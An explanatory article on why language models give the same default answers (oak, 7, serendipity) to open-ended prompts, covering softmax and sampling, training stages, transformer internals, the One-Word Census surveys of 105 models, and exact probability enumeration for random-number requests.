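# How language models choose default examples, and which internal features drive the choice

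## What a default example is and how a model produces one

A default example is the answer a language model gives most often when many answers are equally valid and nothing in the prompt favours one over the others. When someone types "Name a tree", most models reply "oak", although hundreds of other replies would be correct. The usual reply to "Pick a number from 1 to 10" is 7. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put the tree request and others like it to 105 models, and *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines the choice of numbers.

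A model that answers 7 when asked for a number, or oak when asked for a tree, has not made a mistake. As Huang and Liu write in *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose among whole numbers, "Equal validity does not require equal probability." A teacher who wants an example of a tree may well be better served by an oak than by a hornbeam. A request for a *random* number is different, since it arguably asks for every number to have the same chance. Models also have to settle on one option when a user leaves the programming language open, or when several tools would do the same job. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) points out that many people put the same question to a few models, so a fixed choice narrows what all of them see.

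A model's answer distribution is the probability it gives to each possible answer to a fixed prompt. The most probable answer, called the modal answer, is the default, whether its probability is high or low. If a model choosing among ten numbers gave 7 a probability of 12% and spread the rest evenly over the others, 7 would be its default, just as it would be at 95%. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model concentrates its probability on a few answers although many are valid. The model may still be able to produce the other answers. To test this, Hou and Tang add a clue that leaves only one answer correct and check whether the model gives it. This separates answers the model can no longer produce from those it can produce but gives a low probability by default.

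Huang and Liu use "preference" for the way a model allocates probability among valid answers in a given context, and the word has that meaning here. A model that prefers oak is more likely to produce "oak" than other valid answers, though a different prompt may change that probability. The term doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

### From prompt to answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The software that runs the model first assembles the text, which usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's words. The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings pass through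 the layers of a neural network, and the last layer outputs one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token and appends it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

The formula is the softmax. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

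$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that equals 1 in the plain case. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model had only three trees to choose from, with logits of 4, 2 and 1.

| Tree | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 4 | 84.4% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| Maple | 2 | 11.4% | 1.8% | 23.1% |
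| Larch | 1 | 4.2% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

The exponential gives oak far more than the 57% it would get if probability were proportional to score, because the odds between two answers depend on the difference between their logits. At temperature 1, a lead of 2 makes oak about 7.4 times as probable as maple. Halving the temperature doubles the lead and makes oak about 55 times as probable. A modest lead in score is therefore enough to make the answer look almost fixed.

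How fixed a default example looks also depends on how the software picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would return "oak" every time in this example, even if oak led maple by only a tenth of a logit, or roughly 52% to 48%. Repeated greedy answers are therefore no evidence that the probability is concentrated on one token, as Huang and Liu also note. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. With the numbers in the table, eight separate requests would all return "oak" about 26% of the time at temperature 1 and about 85% at temperature 0.5.

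Many services trim the list before sampling. In top-k sampling, the software keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. In top-p sampling, it keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. At a top-p of 0.8 and temperature 1, oak's 84.4% passes the threshold alone, so maple and larch would never appear. Anyone who saw only the replies would conclude that the model had a single answer, even though it assigned almost a sixth of the probability to the other two.

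Some answers take more than one token. If a model writes 17 as "1" followed by "7", the probability of 17 is the probability of "1", times the probability of "7" after "1", times the probability that no further digit follows. "Oak" and "oak" may also be different tokens, in which case an investigator has to add their probabilities to get the probability of the answer. When a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, the probabilities at the moment of answering depend on that reasoning, so the answer distribution is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced.

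### Frequency, typicality and salience

The claim that models answer "oak" because it is the obvious tree is ambiguous. "Obvious" could mean at least three things, and each requires different data to test.

Frequency is how often a word or concept occurs in a stated body of text. Naming the text matters because counts in newspapers differ from counts in film subtitles. Counts of a word also differ from counts of a concept. A count of the word "ash" includes volcanic and cigarette ash as well as the tree, and most occurrences of "plane" don't refer to trees.

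Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge something to be. Researchers measure it by asking people for ratings. Most people would rate a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, regardless of how often penguins appear in children's books.

Salience is how readily something comes to mind as an example. Psychologists measure it in people by asking for members of a category and counting which ones come first, and they publish the counts as category-production norms. The most salient example may not be the most typical. In December, many people might name a fir first without thinking it a better example of a tree than an oak. For a model, the nearest counterpart to salience is the distribution of its answers, so saying that oak is "salient to the model" only restates how often the model answers "oak". Human salience is a separate measure, because a model's answers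 may or may not match what people name first.

All three measures tend to rise together, because people often write about things that come readily to mind and models learn from what people write. Researchers can tell which measure, if any, a model's default follows only in categories where the top example differs between measures.

### The stages of training

The logits depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers learned during training. A large model has billions of them. Developers train models in stages and save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. An investigator can use these checkpoints to ask a model the same question before and after each stage.

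In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. This average is lowest when the probabilities match the proportions in which tokens actually follow a context, so pretraining pushes the model towards an estimate of what writers put next. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with another request of the same sort. To get a base model to name a tree, one has to write a prompt in which the name of a tree is the natural continuation.

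Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example prompts paired with the responses they want, often tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and train the model to predict the responses token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it covers only the response. If a dataset contains a request to name a tree and the response is "oak", training raises the probability of "oak" and lowers the combined probability of the other answers, because the probabilities must add up to one.

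Preference training uses comparisons made by a judge, which is either a person or another model. For each prompt, the judge marks one of two responses as better, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs directly, while older methods first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model using its scores.

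Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or instructions to include a certain keyword. The model generates responses, and training makes the ones that pass more probable. A program that checked replies to "Name a tree" would pass any tree, so the reward would not directly favour oak over larch. If a default shifts during this stage, the cause is more likely to be training on other tasks or chance differences in what the model sampled.

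*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models well suited to this kind of work, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints from every stage of training. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A stage called midtraining then added 100 billion tokens of selected material, and a third stage used another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. The "Think" models, which write out their reasoning, and the "Instruct" models, which answer directly, both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. A third line, "RL-Zero", applied reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT.

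The Olmo 3 team deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, so even the base model has been trained on text in the style of an assistant. The order of the training stages varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning for the earlier OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5, another open model. A checkpoint taken just after DPO has therefore been through reinforcement learning in Apertus 1.5 but not in OLMo 2.

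### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, has 126 layers.

The residual stream is the running total at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives that token's logit. Because the layers add their contributions, an investigator can estimate how much each one contributed to putting oak ahead of maple. These estimates need some care because the network rescales the vector before computing the logits, and the scale depends on everything in the stream.

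Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, divides by a constant, and applies a softmax to get weights. It then sums the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. This is how information about the word "tree" can reach the position where the answer begins. The large Llama model has 128 heads in each layer, or more than 16,000 in all.

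Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), also known as feedforward layers, sit between the rounds of attention and work on each position separately. Each of an MLP's many neurons computes a single number from the residual stream, its activation $z$, and adds $z\mathbf{v}$ to the stream, where $\mathbf{v}$ is a fixed vector learned in training. If $\mathbf{v}$ points more towards the stored vector for "oak" than towards the one for "maple", a positive activation raises oak's score relative to maple's. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a typical neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to a concept or function. They extract these features with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

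The last part is a cache of keys and values. A model generates one token at a time, and the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions in memory to avoid recomputing them at every step. This cache can preserve the effect of an experimental edit after the edit is removed. Suppose a researcher alters one neuron just before the model begins to write a number, and removes the alteration before the network processes the first digit. Even if that digit is the same "1" as before, the cache still holds keys and values from the altered run, which can influence the second digit.

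### The order of an investigation

An investigator begins by measuring the default, because a handful of replies at an unknown temperature gives little information about the underlying distribution. The investigator then tests the simple explanations, frequency and typicality, which doesn't require examining the model's internals. If they fall short, the investigator compares checkpoints to find the training stage at which the default appeared, and examines that stage's data and rewards as possible causes. Searching the network for heads, neurons or features that favour the answer requires access to the model's weights and yields only candidates. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, treat their diagrams of a model's internal steps as hypotheses until an experiment on the model itself supports them. The investigator therefore finishes by changing a suspected cause and checking whether the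 answer changes, and which answer replaces it.

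## Asking for one word and counting the answers

An investigator can measure a model's default by asking it for one word many times and counting the replies. The method requires no access to the model's weights or probabilities, so it also works on closed commercial models. The third version of Parikh's One-Word Census, dated October 2026, used this method on 105 models from more than twenty developers. The two earlier versions covered 44 models and 31 prompts.

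### The procedure

Each of the 96 prompts calls for a one-word reply, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The categories range from fruit, tools and cheese to painters, deserts, virtues and car brands. One prompt has no category and is just "Pick a word." Parikh sent every prompt to each model eight times, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. Each request started a new conversation, so a model couldn't see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

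The full design calls for 80,640 replies. Parikh collected only 78,708, mainly because some models became unavailable before the list of prompts grew from 31 to 96. Of the replies collected, 99.5% contained a usable answer.

A program then reduced each reply to a single word. It converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation and emoji, and kept the last word, so "A common color is blue." counted as "blue". It discarded single letters, bare acknowledgements such as "Okay", and replies of more than 15 words. It also merged plurals with singulars and merged variants on a reviewed list, such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus". Two answers then counted as the same only if they matched exactly.

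Exact matching avoids a problem that Parikh ran into in a pilot, which set no limit on reply length and compared embeddings of whole replies. Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, looked like the clearest outlier because of the length and formatting of its replies. When it had to answer in one word, it gave almost no answers that other models didn't also give.

### Scoring a model against the others

Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, using the pooled answers of all the other models as the reference. This pool is called the field. If $n(a)$ is the number of times answer $a$ occurs in the field for a category, its surprisal is

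$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n(a)+1}{N+V}$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers in the field and $V$ is the number of distinct answers in the field and the model's own replies taken together. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers in all categories.

The field excludes the model under test because an unusual answer that the model repeated eight times would otherwise add to its own count and look less unusual than it is. Adding 1 to the numerator (add-one smoothing) gives a small probability to an answer that no other model produced. Without it, that probability would be zero and the surprisal infinite.

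Suppose the other models answered "Name a cheese" with cheddar seven times, gouda twice and brie once, and the model under test said cheddar once and feta once. Then $N$ is 10, and $V$ is 4 because feta adds a fourth cheese.

| Answer | Count in the field | Smoothed probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheddar | 7 | 8/14 | 0.81 bits |
| Gouda | 2 | 3/14 | 2.22 bits |
| Brie | 1 | 2/14 | 2.81 bits |
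| Feta | 0 | 1/14 | 3.81 bits |

The model's score for this category is the average of 0.81 bits for cheddar and 3.81 bits for feta, or 2.31 bits. Each additional bit halves the probability, so feta is one eighth as probable as cheddar.

In the census itself, the field holds about 830 answers per category. A model that says "oak" scores roughly a tenth of a bit, while a model that names a tree no other model named scores nearly 10 bits. A fairly small number of unique answers can therefore dominate an average, so Parikh also reports how often each model gives an answer that no other model gave, and how often its answer differs from the field's most common one. Self-distinctness is the number of different answers a model gives divided by the number of runs. Over eight runs it can range from 0.125, when the model always repeats itself, to 1.

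### How concentrated the answers are

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounts for at least 80% of all replies from all models. In the median category, the most common answer accounts for 58%.

| Prompt | Modal answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a constellation | Orion | 97% |
| Name a tree | Oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | Hammer | 95% |
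| Name a vegetable | Carrot | 92% |
| Pick a word | Serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | Diamond | 30% |
| Name a virtue | Honesty | 23% |

Answers vary most in categories with no single obvious member, such as reptiles, sounds, smells and countries. Almost any English word would answer "Pick a word", yet 372 of 816 answers were "serendipity". The next most common word, "apple", appeared 44 times, and the models produced 122 different words in all. A later section tests whether word frequency or human habit explains such choices.

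The same pooled share can come from very different patterns within individual models. If "serendipity" makes up 46% of all answers, each model might choose it a little under half the time, or some models might always choose it while the rest never do. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) measured how often each of 165 models repeated its most common answer. The prompts asked for items such as numbers, colours, animals and cities, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and each model usually answered each prompt 30 times. For the median combination of model and prompt, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies, even though eight of the ten tasks asked for a random choice.

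Models can each be this repetitive and still give different answers from one another. Bruckner compared answer distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The median was 0.075 between two halves of one model's replies and 0.489 between different models. Bruckner's prompts differ from Parikh's, so the two results are compatible. Nearly all models can share a default for a category such as trees and still differ when asked for random numbers.

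Parikh also checked whether small or unusual models had inflated the concentration. The 87 models from major American, Chinese and enterprise developers were slightly more concentrated than the whole panel, with "serendipity" at 49%, compared with 28% among the other 18. The two groups still had the same most common answer in 82 of the 96 categories.

### The shared second choice

Models that avoid the most common answer usually give the same alternative as each other. Tesla makes up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and mango 77% of the fruit answers other than apple. Broccoli makes up 83% of the vegetable answers other than carrot, so carrot and broccoli together account for about 99% of all vegetable answers. Excluding carrot would therefore add little variety to a set of vegetables collected from many models.

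Models differ in how far they stray from these second choices. Of Claude Opus 4.5's distinct answers outside the mode, 82% were the field's second or third most common answer. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the figure was 18%.

This makes it hard to tell whether two models resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Two models that often avoid the top answer will often agree simply because models share so many of the same alternatives. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models, allowing for how often each model avoids the top answer and how far down the overall ranking of answers it then goes. No pair stood out, but any single pair shares too few rare answers for this test to detect much.

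Pooling the pairs by family gave a clearer result. Of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, 56 had rare answers most similar to a relative's, compared with about 43 expected from their general habits. In Bruckner's larger samples per model, the model with the closest answer distribution was also from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

### The effect of the request

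Asking for one word might itself create a default. Parikh repeated the categories without that limit and recorded the first answer the model settled on in each reply. Oak's share was 94% with the limit and 95% without it, while the share for "rose" fell from 93% to 85%. The results differed for categories whose answers are names. Picasso made up 59% of the answers for a painter with the limit, but replies without it most often began with Vincent van Gogh. Picasso's lead therefore depends partly on having a familiar one-word name.

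Models still strongly favor a few names when they can write at length. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models to write about a famous physicist. Across 100 samples, the models named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, and they named Einstein most often. A one-word limit may affect which name comes first, but the set of names is narrow even without it.

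The limit matters more for the ranking of models. The scores with and without it had a Spearman correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly. The census is therefore more reliable for identifying the most common tree than for determining one model's exact position among the 105.

A small change of wording can matter too. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", sapphire 27%, ruby 21% and emerald 14%. When Parikh asked the 44 models of the earlier panel for "a precious stone", diamond made up 88%. The models know the same stones in both cases, so the more even split for "gemstone" is weak evidence of how they choose among precious stones in general.

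Software often requests replies in JSON, a format for exchanging data as labelled fields. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated the earlier census's 31 prompts but asked for JSON instead of one word. "Serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of the answers to "Pick a word", and average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories. It changed only where it had been weakly favoured, as with insects, where butterfly replaced ant.

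The output format can change an individual model's default answer. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra named a mango in all twenty chat runs and an apple in all twenty JSON runs.

Asking for XML reduced surprisal about as much as asking for JSON did. Asking for YAML or CSV, which models have to write less often, had no reliable effect across the categories, and asking for the answer in square brackets raised surprisal slightly. Parikh takes these differences as evidence that training models to use tools contributes to the effect, although an experiment on replies alone can't separate that from what models learned about data formats in pretraining. The experiment also used only one wording for each format, so some of the differences might come from the wording. Forcing valid JSON during token selection added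 almost nothing to the effect of asking for it.

### Which models diverge

Scores in the October census range from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. Models tuned to take on personas, grouped with other community-tuned models, averaged 2.50 bits, and small open models averaged 2.33. The averages for the major American, Chinese and enterprise developers were all between 1.54 and 1.59. Parikh describes the divergent models as mostly lightly post-trained and the conventional ones as heavily post-trained assistants. These scores can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in size and developer.

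A high score doesn't necessarily mean good variety. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% came from no other model. These are worth nearly 10 bits each and contribute roughly 3 of the 5.30 bits in its score. Parikh checked 22 of them by hand and judged 15 to be valid examples, such as pectolite for a mineral. Most of the rest were outside the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

A model's score can come from unusual defaults or from answers that vary between runs. Claude Fable 5, at 1.76 bits, has stable but unusual defaults. It named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs. More of DeepSeek v3.2's score of 3.23 bits comes from varied answers. It gave eight identical answers in only 7 of the 96 categories, whereas an earlier version, v3-0324, did so in 35 and scored 1.61 bits. Both versions share a base model, so the difference arose in later training.

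A default that looks stable over a few runs might be luck. In the four-run version of the census, there were 144 cases where a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the most common one across models. When Parikh ran these prompts on the same models twenty more times, the median probability of the unusual answer was 0.90, so most of these defaults were real.

### Separating defaults from sampling

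Setting the temperature to 0 requests greedy decoding, which should remove the effect of wide sampling. Parikh repeated all 96 prompts at this setting and scored the answers against the original field. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score in the panel. Its most probable answers were very conventional, and its earlier score was high only because of random sampling. DeepSeek v3.2 fell to 2.03, and Phi-4 fell to 3.32, still the highest.

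Parikh counted a service as applying the setting if self-distinctness over four runs fell by at least 0.05. Of the 105 services, 47 failed this test, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

The requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards them to the companies that host each model. According to OpenRouter's developer guide *Provider Routing*, a host that doesn't support a setting can still receive the request and will ignore the setting, unless the sender asks to exclude such hosts. OpenRouter also warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting without returning an error. So if setting the temperature to 0 doesn't change the answers, an investigator can't conclude that they were already the most probable ones.

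Some of the 47 services may have applied the setting without a visible change in their results. Self-distinctness can't fall below 0.25 over four runs, and Claude Opus 4.5 already repeats nearly every answer, so its score has almost no room to fall by another 0.05.

Because of these difficulties, Parikh also calculated a score that uses only each model's most frequent answer in each category. This score doesn't depend on the temperature setting and gives little weight to wide sampling. WizardLM-2's score fell to 1.95 bits, while Claude Fable 5's hardly changed, at 1.81. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.08. The new ranking correlated at 0.90 with the original, so wide sampling explains some prominent divergences but not the overall order.

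### Reasoning and hosting

The census used each service's default reasoning setting. For 25 models that allow reasoning to be turned off, the average score was 1.54 bits at the default and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and 22 were more conventional at the default. A developer's choice of default setting can therefore make a model look more conventional without any change to its weights.

This doesn't account for the lowest scores in the panel. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 are three of the four most conventional models, and according to OpenRouter's documentation, Anthropic's models reason only when the request turns reasoning on.

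Switching reasoning off doesn't always work either. Bruckner tried to disable it for every model and still found written reasoning in 0.76% of the replies, from 14 combinations of model and host. Other services charged for 40 to 60 tokens when the visible reply was one word. Bruckner excluded these replies and services because the answer might have followed hidden reasoning. In Parikh's comparison, any service that ignored the request would make the effect of reasoning look smaller than it is.

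The company that hosts an open model can also affect its answers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. The median divergence was 0.227 between hosts, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's data and 0.463 between different models. In ten of the pairs, the hosts' answers differed more than those of some pairs of different models. Compressed weights or an updated version could cause this without any deception. OpenRouter spreads requests for a model over several hosts by default, so a single row of the census may combine slightly different systems. Parikh repeated part of the earlier census with the two DeepSeek models on the same host and found the same contrast.

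### Whether the panel determines the result

A model's surprisal depends on which other models are in the panel. A family with many members could make its own answers look normal, and a panel with more small models would give every model a different score. Parikh rescored each model against a panel without its relatives, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.993 with the original. GPT-5.6 Sol moved most visibly, from 25th to 17th, because the panel contains 16 GPT models.

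Both ends of the ranking were also stable when Parikh compared only 15 randomly chosen models at a time. Over 200 such draws, Phi-4, Hermes 4 70B and DeepSeek v3.2 remained the most divergent, and Claude Opus 4.5 was usually the least divergent. Changing the amount added in the smoothing made almost no difference.

The choice of categories matters somewhat more. Rankings from two random halves of the 96 categories had a median correlation of 0.87. Many neighbouring models in the ranking have overlapping confidence intervals, so a difference of a few places has no clear meaning.

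The models' answers changed little over the three months of the study. For 41 models that were still available, Parikh compared the July answers with those from September and October. The divergence was 0.031 per category, hardly more than the 0.028 between random halves of the same data. The most common answer changed in only two categories, from sapphire to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects, and no answer had a strong lead in either category.

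### Change across releases

Newer models tend to give more conventional answers, but the trend isn't uniform. Parikh ordered 58 models from six major lineages by release. Scores fell in the GPT line, from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and in the Gemini, Grok and Qwen lines. DeepSeek's scores moved up and down. Claude's fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then rose for several fifth-generation models, including Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Others, such as Sonnet 5 at 1.19, stayed low.

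Across all six lineages, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27. If release order made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would arise about 4% of the time. But this figure mixes large and small models, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that smaller Llama and Qwen models produced more unique answers than larger ones. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier within each lineage, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce.

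The decline persisted within tiers for GPT, Grok, Gemini's smaller Flash models and Qwen's largest models. Excluding Claude strengthened the overall correlation to −0.40, but Parikh decided to exclude it after seeing the data, so it's weak evidence for a general rule. The results support a decline in four lineages and a partial reversal in Claude.

Reasoning may also contribute to the decline. GPT-3.5 answers immediately, while later GPT models can reason first. For the 25 models in the reasoning comparison, the default setting lowered the average score by 0.56 bits, more than half the total fall in the GPT line. Comparing models within a tier doesn't remove this influence.

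The panel's mix of older and newer models doesn't explain the differences between them. Because the panel contains many recent models, their shared answers could have become the standard for judging older ones. But when Parikh built panels with equal numbers of models from three release periods, the ranking hardly changed (correlation 0.986).

Longer answers show a similar trend. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected replies from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects and answered 100 open-ended requests from real users. The researchers sorted the models into nine release periods and, within each period, measured the average distance between the embeddings of replies from different developers' models. That distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the object task,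 and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the user requests. Both downward trends held in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different models representing each family.

This supports the idea that models from different developers have become more alike, but the measure covers whole replies, including their length and layout. Parikh's pilot with Ernie 4.5 showed that length and layout can strongly affect embeddings. If developers had only adopted a common style for lists of suggestions, the distances might shrink even if the suggestions stayed equally varied. Patel and colleagues leave tests of response length and structure to future work.

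## Computing the exact probability of every answer: random numbers

In the One-Word Census, Parikh could request a temperature but often couldn't confirm that the service had applied it. The setting matters because the count of each reply depends on both the probabilities the model computes and the decoder, the part of the software that picks tokens. If a model answers 17 in 90 of 100 calls, its own probability for 17 may be about 0.9, or much lower if top-p sampling removed most of the alternatives.

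A request for a whole number between 1 and 30 has only 30 valid answers, so anyone who has the model's weights can compute the probability of each one instead of sampling. Samar Ansari calls this method enumeration and applied it to 18 lines of open models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. Ansari asked the models for a random integer between 1 and N, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100, and told them to reply with only the number.

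### The probability of a complete answer

For each integer $n$, Ansari computes

$$P(n) = \sum_{s \in S_n} \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{m} p(s_k \mid s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})\Big)\, p(\text{end} \mid s)$$

Here $S_n$ is the set of token sequences that spell $n$, and $s$ is one of those sequences, with tokens $s_1$ to $s_m$. Every probability on the right also depends on the prompt, which the formula omits.

Ansari computes the probability of each number with and without a leading space, because most tokenisers treat these as different tokens, and adds the two probabilities. Counting only one form would give a wrong distribution that still looked plausible.

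Running the network once on the prompt followed by a spelling gives all the factors of the product, so even N = 100 takes at most 200 short runs.

The last term, the stop factor, is the probability that the model ends its answer there. Suppose a model first writes "1" with probability 0.4. After "1", it stops with probability 0.05 and writes "7" with probability 0.6. After "17", it stops with probability 0.95.

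| Answer | Probability of the digits | Probability of stopping | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 17 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.228 |

The answer 17 is more than eleven times as probable as 1, but without the stop factor 1 would look more probable, because the 0.4 covers every answer that begins with "1", including 17. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in training models to spread their answers evenly. It suggests adding an end-of-sequence token to every target, because otherwise a longer answer can never be more probable than its own beginning.

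Ansari counts the end-of-sequence token, the markers that close a chat turn, and line breaks as stops. A number followed by a line break therefore counts as a bare number, even if the chat model would have gone on to write a second line. Ansari didn't repeat the calculation without counting line breaks as stops.

The same stored logits, from a single set of runs, also give exact results for 29 combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p. Temperature acts on each token, so Ansari applies it at every position and then multiplies the resulting token probabilities, instead of applying it to the final probability of 17. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for temperature 1 with no top-k or top-p trimming.

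### Valid mass

Adding $P(n)$ over the integers from 1 to N gives the valid mass, the probability that the model replies with a bare number in the range and stops. Dividing each $P(n)$ by the valid mass gives the conditional distribution, the probability of each number given that the answer is valid. If the valid mass in the invented case were 0.9, the conditional probability of 17 would be 0.228/0.9, or about 0.25.

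A low valid mass can make the conditional distribution misleading. The base version of Mistral-7B seemed to choose numbers more evenly than any other model in the study, but its valid mass was only 0.027, so the result described less than 3% of what it would write. The tuned version often began with a digit but almost never stopped after the number, so its valid mass was below 0.00005. Ansari therefore required a valid mass of at least 0.10 for the main comparisons.

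Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, computed the probability of every two-digit decimal from 0.00 to 0.99 in Meta's LLaMA models. They also reported the total, which they called "containment" and Ansari calls valid mass. This contradicts Ansari's belief that all earlier studies of random numbers relied on sampling and that none reported valid mass. Their candidates all had the same length, so none was the beginning of another. Ansari adds a stop factor that allows for answers of different lengths, and a much larger comparison of base and tuned models.

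### Distance from an even spread

Ansari measures how uneven a distribution is by its total variation distance from the uniform distribution:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P_{\text{cond}}(n) - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

The distance from a uniform distribution is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. If a model choosing from 1 to 5 gave 3 a probability of 0.6 and each other number 0.1, the distance would be half of (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), which is 0.4. With N numbers to choose from, the maximum is 1 − 1/N, reached when one number has all the probability. For N = 30, that is 0.967.

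Sampling tends to overstate this distance. In 100 draws from 1 to 30, even a perfect random number generator would produce some numbers more often than others by chance, and the observed distance would average about 0.22. Nine of the 16 base models that passed Ansari's threshold are closer to uniform than that, so 100 samples would give a poor estimate of their distance.

To check the computed values, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, at N = 30 and temperature 0.7. The most common answer, 15, had a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency of 0.587. The computed distance was 0.708 and the sampled distance was 0.728, slightly too high, as expected. This was the only such check, so a tokenisation error in another model could have gone unnoticed.

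### Base models against tuned models

For 15 of the model lines, both the base model and its tuned version gave usable answers. Ansari gave each base model a short text with two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, followed by the real request and "A:". The tuned models received the request in their normal chat format, with "Answer: " already written at the start of the reply. Both formats required the model to begin with the number.

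All 15 tuned models were further from uniform than their base models. At N = 30, tuning raised the distance from uniform for Google's gemma-3-4b from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum.

| Model | Base distance | Tuned distance | Base model's top number | Tuned model's top number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
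| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

A base model's most likely answer is a poor guide to the tuned model's. The base version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.031, slightly below an even share, and the tuned version gave it 0.9996. In Qwen3-1.7B, 17 was the base version's most likely answer, at 0.178, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and almost never chose 17. The probability of 17 rose after tuning in ten of the 15 pairs and fell in five.

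The decoder explains little of this. At temperature 1, setting top-p to 0.95 moved a distribution by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082. Top-p can have a larger effect at lower temperatures. For Qwen3-0.6B in ordinary chat at temperature 0.7, the same setting raised the top answer's probability from 0.579 to 0.799 on one of Ansari's two computers.

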